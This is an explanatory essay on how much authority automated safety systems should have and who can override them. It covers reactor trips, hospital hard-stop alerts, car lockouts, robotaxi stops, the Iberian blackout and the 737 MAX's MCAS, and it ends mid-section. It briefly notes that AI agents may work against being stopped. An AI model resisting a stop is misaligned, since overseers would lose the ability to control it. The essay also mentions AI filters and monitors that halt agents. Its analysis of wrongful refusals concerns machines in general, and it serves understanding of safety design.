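# How much authority an autonomous safety system should have, and who must be able to override it

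## What does it mean for a machine to have authority over safety?

A safety system is a machine, or part of one, designed to detect danger in a process and act to prevent harm. Some safety systems only sound a warning. Others can block a command or stop a chemical plant, a train or a car on their own. A machine's authority is what it is permitted and able to do without a human's consent. Engineers in aviation, medicine, transport and the process industries have had to decide how much authority to give these systems and which people, if any, should be able to override them.

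Some chemical plants had given software such authority by the 1970s. Les Chambers, who spent ten years in the computer control of chemical reactors, described the arrangement in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (2023), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. One team wrote the software that controlled the reactor. A separate safety authority wrote the "abort" program, which recognised well-established dangerous states and moved the reactor to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. When the two programs conflicted, the abort program prevailed.

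Many industrial reactions give off heat, and a hotter mixture reacts faster and gives off still more heat, so the plant has to keep stirring and cooling the contents of the reaction vessel. HSE's *Control systems*, the British safety regulator's guidance for major-hazard sites, gives the example of a stirrer that loses its blades, which reduces cooling and can let the reaction run away. An abort program for such a vessel might repeatedly compare the instrument readings with a list of dangerous combinations, such as a temperature above some limit while the cooling water has stopped flowing. If the readings matched one, the program would close the feed valves, start the emergency cooling and perhaps inject a chemical that slows the reaction, whatever commands the control software was sending.

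The list could not have been long, because the computer that Dow Chemical brought into general use for plant control in 1972 had between 4 and 32 kilobytes of memory (Walker, Sederlund and colleagues, 2006, *The MOD Squad*). Chambers calls his plant's abort code primitive by today's standards "but still very effective". He does not report how often it acted or how often it acted wrongly, so this assessment is one engineer's recollection.

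This reactor illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. To refuse is to decline a command or to keep a process from starting. For example, the operator presses the button for the feed valve, and the valve stays shut because the stirrer is off. To park is to bring a running process to a halt or a holding state and keep it there until someone releases it. Parking requires a safe state, a condition in which the process can remain without causing harm. The need to remain there makes this a demanding requirement. Under the *Glossary of terms* that ONR, the British nuclear regulator, wrote for the 2026 draft of its assessment principles, a reactor counts as stable only if margins such as spare cooling capacity are holding, growing or at least ample, with high confidence that this will last. Some processes have no safe state, or have one only for a time.

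People can override or bypass a safety system. In an override, a person sets aside the system's decision in one case, as when an operator knows that a thermometer has failed and keeps the plant running. A bypass switches a safety function off for a period. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines a bypass as deliberate but temporary, and separates bypasses for maintenance, testing or repair from those for a mode of operation in which the plant does not need the protection. The safety system can still respond to the next danger after an override, but a bypassed function is unavailable until the bypass ends. Chambers does not mention whether anyone at his plant could override or bypass the abort code.

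He does stress that different people wrote it. If one team writes both programs and misunderstands the chemistry, it can make the same mistake in the control software and the protective software. HSE therefore asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system, and suggests using different technology, manufacturers or software where a plant relies on more than one protective system. Control and safety functions can also be separated within the same hardware. Walker and colleagues recount that Dow did this in the 1990s by keeping them apart in the logic.

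### A ladder of authority

Safety systems differ in how far they go before a human has to agree. Four rungs cover most of them.

| Rung | What the machine does without asking | A familiar device |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Signals the danger and leaves the action to a person | A smoke alarm |
| Refuse | Blocks a command or a start | A microwave oven that will not start with its door open |
| Park | Halts the process and holds it until someone releases it | A household circuit breaker, which stays off until someone resets it |
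| Take over | Works the controls itself while the process goes on | Stability control in a car, which brakes single wheels in a skid |

Process engineers call the lower three rungs alarms, interlocks and trips. An interlock resets itself when the condition that caused it clears, so the start button works again once the oven door is closed. HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves unless there is adequate justification. This gives a trip more power, because the process stays stopped until a person has looked at it. The abort programs were mainly on this third rung. They took control from the other software, but only for long enough to bring the reactor to rest.

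A safety system may need authority to act, not just warn, because a warning protects people only if someone responds correctly, and people under pressure often don't. HSE's working figure for a well-designed system is that the operator fails to take the right action about 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. In a 1970s review, *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, the chemical engineer F.P. Lees similarly concluded that the chance of an operator acting effectively in an emergency is too low to rely on for safety, though high enough to be very useful. He saw this as the reason plants were turning to automatic trips. He also thought shutdown was a rather drastic answer to many faults, and wanted control systems that could respond in stages, with the operator correcting problems before a trip became necessary.

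At a higher level of machine authority, safety no longer depends on a person's reaction but depends more on the machine being right, so a higher level isn't necessarily better.

### Authority and autonomy

Autonomy is how long a machine can work without human input, and it is easy to confuse with authority. A household circuit breaker may work untouched for thirty years, which gives it a lot of autonomy, but it has little authority because it can only cut the current.

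Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar distinction for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with software tools. One of their examples is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. It is highly autonomous but can affect almost nothing. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for guidance has a longer reach and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two properties as independent axes with five levels each, and counts the information a system can access as part of its reach. Similarly, a trip on a plant cannot act on pressure if it has no pressure gauge.

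A machine's authority is narrower than its reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for whatever an agent can get at: its tools, its permissions, and the systems it can talk to. Authority is the part of that space where the machine may act without prior approval. A computer that is connected to every valve on a site but needs a signature before it moves any of them has a large action space and hardly any authority.

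A survey of AI systems that look after large computer services, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), ranks them in this way. Of 22 published systems built on language models, 14 only gave advice or analysis when their developers tested them. Six chose what to investigate but could change nothing. None acted under step-by-step human approval, and two made repairs on their own within fixed bounds. One of those two, Nissist, carries out the repairs that its software supports and hands the rest to the engineers on call. The survey also found less evidence for systems with more authority, because trying out a real action exposes the live service to the errors the trial is meant to measure. Reactor trips have the same problem, since starting a runaway to test one would be dangerous.

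A machine can have more authority over some decisions than others. Respondents in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described organisations that give AI agents wide freedom in modernising old software but leave high-stakes decisions about its architecture to humans. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority may become inappropriate without any change to the agent. For example, a temperature limit that suited last year's recipe can be wrong for this year's, even though the wiring and code are the same.

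### Two ways of being wrong

A safety system can stop or refuse something when no danger justifies it (a wrongful stop), or it can fail to act on a real danger (a missed hazard). In most designs, reducing one of these errors increases the other.

Suppose a plant runs 1,000 batches a year (the numbers here are invented). Of these, 990 are healthy and 10 will run away unless something stops them. The safety system checks each batch's temperature once, at the halfway point, and shuts down the reactor if the reading is above a limit. Dangerous batches tend to be hotter at that point, but a healthy one may reach 165°C on a warm day, and a dangerous one may still be at 155°C.

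| Trip limit | Wrongful stops (990 healthy batches) | Missed hazards (10 dangerous batches) |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 100 | 0 |
| 160°C | 20 | 2 |
| 170°C | 2 | 5 |

Because the temperatures of the two groups overlap, moving the limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. At 150°C (the top row), the system misses no dangerous batches, but only 10 of its 110 stops are justified because dangerous batches are rare. Operators who see ten false stops for every justified one will be tempted to override the next stop.

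Better information can reduce both false trips and missed hazards. Lees describes high-integrity trip systems that shut the plant down only when two out of three sensors agree, a design meant to be very reliable without stopping production too often. If each sensor independently has a probability *p* of giving a false signal, the probability that at least two of the three do so together is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 3 in 10,000 when *p* is 1 in 100. If each sensor also has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to signal a real emergency, the same formula gives the system about a 3 in 10,000 chance of missing it. With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant alone, missed hazards fall to 1 in 10,000, but false trips nearly double compared with a single sensor, to about 2 in 100.

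These calculations assume that the sensors fail independently. One power cut or one blocked pipe can disable all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Voting also doesn't remove the overlap in the table. On a warm day, three working thermometers will all read 165°C, and the plant will lose a healthy batch.

### The average and the worst case

A wrongful stop often does little harm, such as a spoiled batch or a late train. One way to decide how much authority a safety system should have is to weigh these losses against the accidents it prevents and choose the design with the best average result. Worst-case analysis instead limits the system's authority according to the greatest harm that a credible failure could cause.

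The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a reactor could have either of two hypothetical trip systems. The first can only shut the reactor down. It does so wrongly 20 times a year, spoiling a batch each time at a cost of $10,000, so its mistakes cost $200,000 a year. The second is more sophisticated and makes only two such mistakes a year, costing $20,000, but it also has the authority to dump the reactor's contents into an outdoor pit. Once in 10,000 years, on average, a fault will make it do so next to an occupied building, causing $500 million in losses. That averages $50,000 a year, which brings the second system's total to $70,000, far less than the first's. A worst-case analyst would instead compare a spoiled batch with a poisoned building, and would probably withhold the authority to dump or require a person's consent for it.

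The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, calls an analysis a "best estimate" if it aims for the most accurate answer, without deliberate bias, and "conservative" if it leans to the safe side. A "bounding case" is a single situation that is more extreme, in every important respect, than all the situations it represents. System-safety lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define a "hazard" as a state that will lead to an accident under a particular set of worst-case surrounding conditions. For example, following another car too closely is a hazard because it will lead to a crash if that car brakes.

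The word "credible" limits which scenarios count. ONR has designers show that a facility withstands specified accident scenarios, but allows less conservative analysis, down to a best estimate, for multiple failures and very improbable sequences. People have to judge where to draw that line, and they can get it wrong.

On a mailing list, Chambers asked his correspondents to imagine a car driving itself at 110 km/h with its driver asleep. The software wrongly detects a woman with a pram and brakes hard, and the lorry behind runs into the car. Bertrand Ricque, a safety standards specialist at the French company Safran, replied that established practice permits a machine to act alone only where designers can list all the states that lead to the losses they have identified and keep their probability tolerably low, as with emergency shutdown in process plants. Otherwise a human must be able to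 perceive, interpret and arbitrate. He argued that designers cannot list all those states for AI, because no set of training examples can cover a practically infinite range of situations. Chambers agreed, but answered that one can still identify the most probable dangers and deal with them, perhaps with a separate "abort" AI. His approach is good for average outcomes but weaker against the worst case, since the most harmful situation may not be among the most probable.

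Some modern safety systems resemble the abort programs. Filters in front of AI models block requests that look dangerous. Monitors watch AI agents and can halt them. Self-driving cars stop themselves when they can't continue safely.

*Operator or Automation?*, an episode of the safety engineering podcast DisasterCast, describes a dispute in older industries that it calls the "Question of Final Authority": should automation prevent the states that its designers judge dangerous, or should the operator be able to use any control at any time? A hospital infusion pump, which delivers drugs at a set rate, can take both approaches. It may treat a dose limit as a soft protection, which the person at the controls can overrule with deliberate extra effort, or as a hard protection, which that person cannot overrule. Someone else, such as a pharmacist or the manufacturer, may still be able to lift a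 hard limit. Anyone who designs a safety system therefore has to decide both how much authority the machine should have and who can overrule it.

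## When is refusing or stopping itself dangerous?

A safety system that can only block commands or stop a process cannot steer into a crowd, but it can still harm people. Some halts injure people directly, others withhold something a person needs at once, and a halt in one place can cause others elsewhere. In the batch reactor, a wrongful trip spoils a batch, so the worst mistake wastes little more than time and money.

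### Three kinds of stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, distinguishes three older patterns of stopping by what each requires.

The red button beside an escalator is a simple kind of stop. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe, but someone has to be willing to do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. An emergency stop can also injure riders because it takes effect immediately. Washington's transit authority at first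 didn't publicise its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make people fall.

A chemical plant has to be shut down in a fixed order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. If someone cut all the power to a stirred reactor, the feed would stop, but the stirring and cooling might stop too, while the chemicals already in the vessel kept reacting. A safe shutdown therefore requires equipment built for the purpose and operators trained to use it. Even when a US federal court clears a workplace because of imminent danger, it may not exclude the people needed to shut the process down safely.

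On a railway, the danger of stopping lies mostly outside the train, because a stopped train is an obstacle to the one behind it. Other people therefore have to know about the stop. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km) and clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Radio and electrical circuits in the track have since replaced the walk. The need to coordinate is also why the passenger alarm on modern trains does not apply the brakes between stations. It alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This went wrong in 2013, when passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train at Holland Park pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

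Perez's fourth pattern is the AI agent, which can combine these difficulties and may also work against the stop.

### A refusal in a hospital

A refusal might seem milder than a halt, since nothing has started yet. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a refusal in a randomised trial published in 2010. Hospital computers show doctors so many warnings that doctors stop reading them, and Strom's team wanted one that a doctor could not simply click away. They picked warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

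Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the new alert as a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

The trial ran at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the new group and after 20 of 148 (14%) in the comparison group.

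By that measure the alert worked four times as well. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the alert group had waited too long for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave other patients with only the pharmacist.

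Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of the four patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the system "actually hurt people". Either way, the trial's measure of success could not have revealed the problem, because an order that a doctor gave up on counted as a success whether the patient was better off without the drug or urgently needed it. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

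Four delays in 194 alerts is about 1 in 50. Whether that was too many depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, which the trial's main measure did not capture. More broadly, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing with alerts. It lists Strom's trial as an exception, along with a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. In both cases the machine was holding back a treatment, which is dangerous because a sick patient may soon get worse without it.

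### Cars that refuse to start

In Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, the US Congress directed NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The detection must be passive, so the driver would not have to blow into a tube.

There is a strong case for trying to prevent impaired driving with technology. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. But Americans make about 227 billion trips a year, so a system that was right 99.9% of the time would be wrong about 227 million times a year, or about 620,000 times a day. NHTSA gives a lower figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors but shows no calculation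 for it.

Most of these errors would fall on sober drivers, because most drivers are sober. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Suppose that each episode is one trip and that the system errs once in 1,000 trips with drunk and sober drivers alike. A year would then look like this:

| | Impaired driver | Sober driver |
|---|---|---|
| Trips attempted | 127 million | 226.9 billion |
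| Car refuses | 126.9 million | 227 million |
| Car starts | 0.1 million | 226.6 billion |

About 64% of the 354 million refusals would be wrongful. Cutting wrongful refusals to one million a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 227,000 with sober drivers. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to even 99.9% accuracy.

In the same table, the car stops nearly every drunk driver, so much depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does. Usually the driver would arrive late or miss the journey. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, lists cars that refuse to move in an emergency among the objections to the law. This is still a prediction, because no production car has a passive sensor that can measure alcohol at the legal limit. If one trip in 100,000 (an invented figure) were a rush to hospital or an escape from a fire, 227 million wrongful refusals a year would include about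 2,270 such trips. Few of those would end in a death, and some drivers would find another car. An average that counts every refusal as a lost half-hour would leave out the harm in these emergencies.

The errors would probably also affect the same people repeatedly. Newsmax's *Brace for Government 'Kill Switch' in Your Next Car* (2026), an opinion piece against the law, names tiredness, diabetes and neurological disorders as likely triggers. A sensor that mistakes a chronic illness for drunkenness once may well do so again. The article also objects that no federal rule yet defines how a locked-out driver gets the car back. The objection is fair, because the harm from a wrongful refusal depends heavily on how long it lasts.

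The requirement is not about to take effect. The law required a final rule by 15 November 2024, and Dingell and Lujan (2025), two members of Congress who support the requirement, complained to NHTSA that the deadline had passed without action. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off the rule's funding, as Hoodline reports. NHTSA's report the following month gave no date for the rule. By late October the agency still had not formally proposed one, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), another critical article. Its January 2024 notice had only asked the public for information. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, rejects the popular belief that the government is about to start turning off cars remotely. Under the law the car's own software would decide, as Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming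 To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) explains.

NHTSA expects that preventing a drunk driver's car from setting off would work well. It is much less sure what to do once the car is moving, because stopping in a traffic lane could have serious consequences. Separately, NHTSA has asked for research on what a car can safely do when it detects that its driver is impaired, such as slowing down, stopping in the lane or stopping on the shoulder.

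### Cars that stop

Companies that run driverless taxis have already had to choose a safe state for a moving car. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach its safe state. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

A human-driven car hit the pedestrian first, and she ended up in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it set off again to pull over. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect the woman underneath, so the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It might have gone on for 30 metres, but another safety function slowed it to a halt because a wheel was slipping against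 her body.

Cruise's car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only that the car has come to a stable stop. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a light bump from the side. But it takes much more than cutting an electrical circuit, where a breaker only has to open a contact. The car has to drive somewhere, which requires a correct picture of its surroundings, and that picture is least reliable after a collision.

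Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for them could have avoided the dragging entirely. The wait could have been short, because remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and the video they saw included the pedestrian on its bonnet.

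Two years later, waiting for a human caused a problem of its own. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes Waymo robotaxis stopping mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. By the company's account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

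A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm such a system. As a hypothetical example, suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 90, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 40 minutes it holds 1,200 requests, and a car that joins it then will stand in the road for 20 minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as ever and each car is behaving as it would on a normal day.

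A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the company treats each car as independent. Stationary cars can hold up fire engines too, which is one reason emergency crews need a way to move them.

Waymo eventually paused the service with a networked stop, telling its cars to pull over and bringing them back to their depots in waves. It also decided to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights "more decisively". This in effect returned to the cars some of the authority that the confirmation step had reserved for people.

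Human confirmation could help more in the Cruise case than in the Waymo case, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. The Waymo cars already had a workable rule for a dark traffic light, and the fleet encountered one thousands of times in one day. The Cruise car had just hit something it could not identify. Crashes with pedestrians are also rare enough that requests for permission to move after one would hardly ever pile up. A confirmation step makes most sense where a wrong action would be very harmful and few machines are likely to ask at once.

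### Many stops at once

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, is the largest recent example of protective stops triggering one another. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which concluded that many interacting factors, including automatic disconnections, together caused the collapse.

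A power station's protection system disconnects it from the grid when the voltage gets too high, because excess voltage can damage equipment. Disconnecting leaves the station safe, but many of the Spanish generators were also helping to hold down the grid's voltage. They did this by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When one of these generators disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose for all the others.

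ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), its briefing on the findings, sets out the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are off |

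A simple model shows why a chain of this kind either stops by itself or keeps growing. Suppose each disconnection causes, on average, *r* further disconnections. One initial trip leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 trips when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the chain in this model continues until no generators are left to trip. In a real grid, *r* changes from second to second, but the model shows why a small change in protection settings can matter so much.

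Several things in Spain would have raised *r*. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Generators could therefore disconnect at or just above the grid's permitted maximum. Some were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly could not see or control, were also disconnecting.

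Overcautious protection did not cause the blackout by itself, since weak voltage control had already left the grid exposed. At least ten disconnections broke the requirements, but T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips. The trade site Digital Substation fairly concludes that automation designed to safeguard individual assets contributed to the cascade.

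Another protective system, which cuts off customers when generation runs short, activated as designed. It could not stop the collapse because it was built for falling frequency, and this cascade came from rising voltage. People did not have time to step in either. The grid had shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

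### When parking is a safe default

Stopping is safe only if it leaves everyone it affects safe, including people who have nothing to do with the machine. Disconnecting the generators protected them but endangered the grid. The machine must also be able to reach its stopped state safely, which Cruise's robotaxi could not do with a woman underneath it.

A safe state also has to last. On the evening of 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down following the railway's instructions, and the air pressure leaked away. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions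 killed 47 people. Perez recounts that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train once it has stopped, because stopping it had not been the mistake.

Two comparisons of time follow from this. The machine must be able to reach the safe state before the danger strikes:

time to stop < time to harm

And the state must hold until someone can make it permanent or restart the process:

time the state holds > time until help arrives

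A reactor with four hours of emergency cooling passes the second test if a repair crew can restore normal cooling within two hours. The train at Lac-Mégantic failed the test because it had to stand until morning and its brakes did not hold past 1 a.m.

Parking also depends on machines stopping independently, because help takes longer to arrive when many need it at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis stops needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and a crew can recover ten cars an hour. On average, one car stops each hour. If the stops are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same hour is about 1 in 9 million, so the crew will almost always be free. But a power cut that strands 300 cars together gives the same crew 30 hours of work. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this risk. Designers therefore have to ask what happens if every copy of the machine stops for the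 same reason, as well as whether one stop makes the next more likely.

A refusal has to meet the same requirements, because it also leaves someone in a situation they have to stay in. Strom's alert was safe for a patient who could wait for a doctor to sort out the order. A car that wrongly refuses to start is a nuisance if its driver can get the decision reversed in a minute, but perhaps a serious danger if that takes a day and the driver needs to escape a fire.

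If parking fails one of these tests, the designer can often choose something between a full stop and carrying on. The Iberian panel wants small solar systems to stay connected through brief voltage peaks, and wants grid operators to check that other generators do not disconnect too early. A plant can reduce its output in stages. Some processes cannot stop until they reach a particular place. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing.

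## How is the limit on a machine's authority worked out from its worst failure?

Engineers can limit a machine's authority by assuming that it will one day use all of that authority in the wrong direction, estimating how much harm it would do before a person could stop it, and cutting the authority until that harm is tolerable. Regulators had applied a version of this method to autopilots for decades before the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not counter it. Boeing had made a similar calculation for that software, but some of its assumptions were wrong.

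### The calculation

The method has four steps.

1. List the credible failures. These include broken sensors, jammed parts and software faults. They also include a confident wrong judgement, in which every component works as its designers intended and the machine still reaches the wrong conclusion. A self-check that looks for broken parts will not catch that.
2. For each failure, estimate how long the machine would go on acting wrongly before a person stopped it. This is the time the person needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it.
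3. Work out the harm in that time, assuming that the machine acts at full strength in the worst conditions in which it can operate.
4. Reduce the machine's authority, A, until both of these conditions hold:

harm(A, failure, t_notice + t_decide + t_act) ≤ tolerable harm, for every credible failure

strength of the human's countermeasures > A, in every state the process can reach

In an invented example, a car's lane-keeping motor wrongly steers towards the next lane, 0.9 metres away. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and turn the wheel, so the motor must not be able to move the car sideways faster than 0.6 metres a second (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9).

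The driver must also be able to overpower the motor, even with one hand on a bend. If the motor is stronger than the driver, t_act is infinite, and even a very slow drift will eventually put the car in the next lane.

Where harm builds up at a steady rate, the time condition becomes a simple division. If each unit of authority does harm at a rate r, the person needs a total time T to stop it, and the tolerable harm is H, then

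A ≤ H / (r × T)

Halving the response time doubles the authority that the machine can safely have.

### Autopilots and the full-deflection failure

An autopilot moves the same surfaces on the wings and tail as the pilot does. In a full-deflection failure, or "hardover", a fault makes it push one of those surfaces as far as it can. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US aviation regulator's guidance on autopilots and related systems, explains how to test for this. Engineers introduce the fault in flight or in a simulator, under the most critical combination of weight, balance, flap setting, altitude, speed and engine power. The test pilot then has to wait before responding:

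| Phase of flight | Time to recognise the fault | Further wait before acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise or descent | At least 1 second | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring or approach | At least 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Final moments of landing, for example below 80 feet (24 m) | At least 1 second | None | 1 second |

After the delay, the pilot must be able to return the aircraft to its normal attitude by hand, without dangerous manoeuvres or more force than the regulations allow. The test therefore covers both the harm done during the delay and the pilot's ability to undo it.

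Designers can limit an autopilot's authority to contain the effects of a fault, a method the FAA lists along with monitoring, redundancy and action by the crew. The limit can also be a height. If an autopilot lacks protection against its own failures, pilots on some approaches may use it only down to 50 feet above the runway or twice the height the aircraft would lose in a failure, whichever is greater. If the aircraft would lose 80 feet, the pilots must stop using the autopilot at 160 feet.

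For flight tests, the guidance also sets a numerical threshold for "credible". Designers need not demonstrate a failure in flight if they expect it to occur less than once in 10 million flight hours, however severe it would be.

A weak fault that nobody notices can do more harm than a strong one. In cruise, an aircraft may drift off course for a significant time before the crew notices, unless an alarm warns them of the bank. In another invented example, a strong fault rolls the aircraft at 3 degrees a second and the crew responds after 4 seconds, when the bank has reached 12 degrees. A weak fault that rolls it at 0.5 degrees a second and goes unnoticed for a minute takes it to 30 degrees. Designers therefore have to repeat the calculation for weak faults.

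The result depends heavily on the assumed delays, and the evidence for them is poor. After the MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, looked for studies that supported the one-second and three-second figures and found none. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the three-second assumption to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The report also cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. Unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming, a pilot on an ordinary flight does not expect one.

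### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or "trim" it, so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant pushing or pulling on the control column. To raise or lower the nose from moment to moment, they move the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevator cannot make up for it.

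The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is so steep that the wings lose lift, the control column felt lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the stabiliser to push the nose down and so made the column heavier to pull. MCAS acted on its own in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack passed a threshold. The FAA (2020) notes that the MAX does not normally fly in the conditions for which it needed MCAS.

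#### How its authority grew

The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS* reports that two people who worked on the early design wanted to give MCAS as little authority as possible. The safety analysis that Boeing gave the FAA stated a limit of 0.6 degrees. The stabiliser could physically move just under 5 degrees nose-down, Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported in the same newspaper. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* reports that MCAS originally used accelerometers as well as angle-of-attack sensors to prevent false activations.

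Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to correct it. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

A worst-case limit is valid only for the machine that the engineers analysed, so they should have redone the calculation when MCAS's authority increased fourfold. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the US transport department's inspector general faulted the company for failing to submit documents on the changes to the FAA, including the increase in power.

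#### The single sensor

People at Boeing asked about the failure before it occurred. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that in December 2015 an employee who checked designs on the FAA's behalf asked by email whether one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could make MCAS act on a false reading. When someone raised a similar question six months later, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

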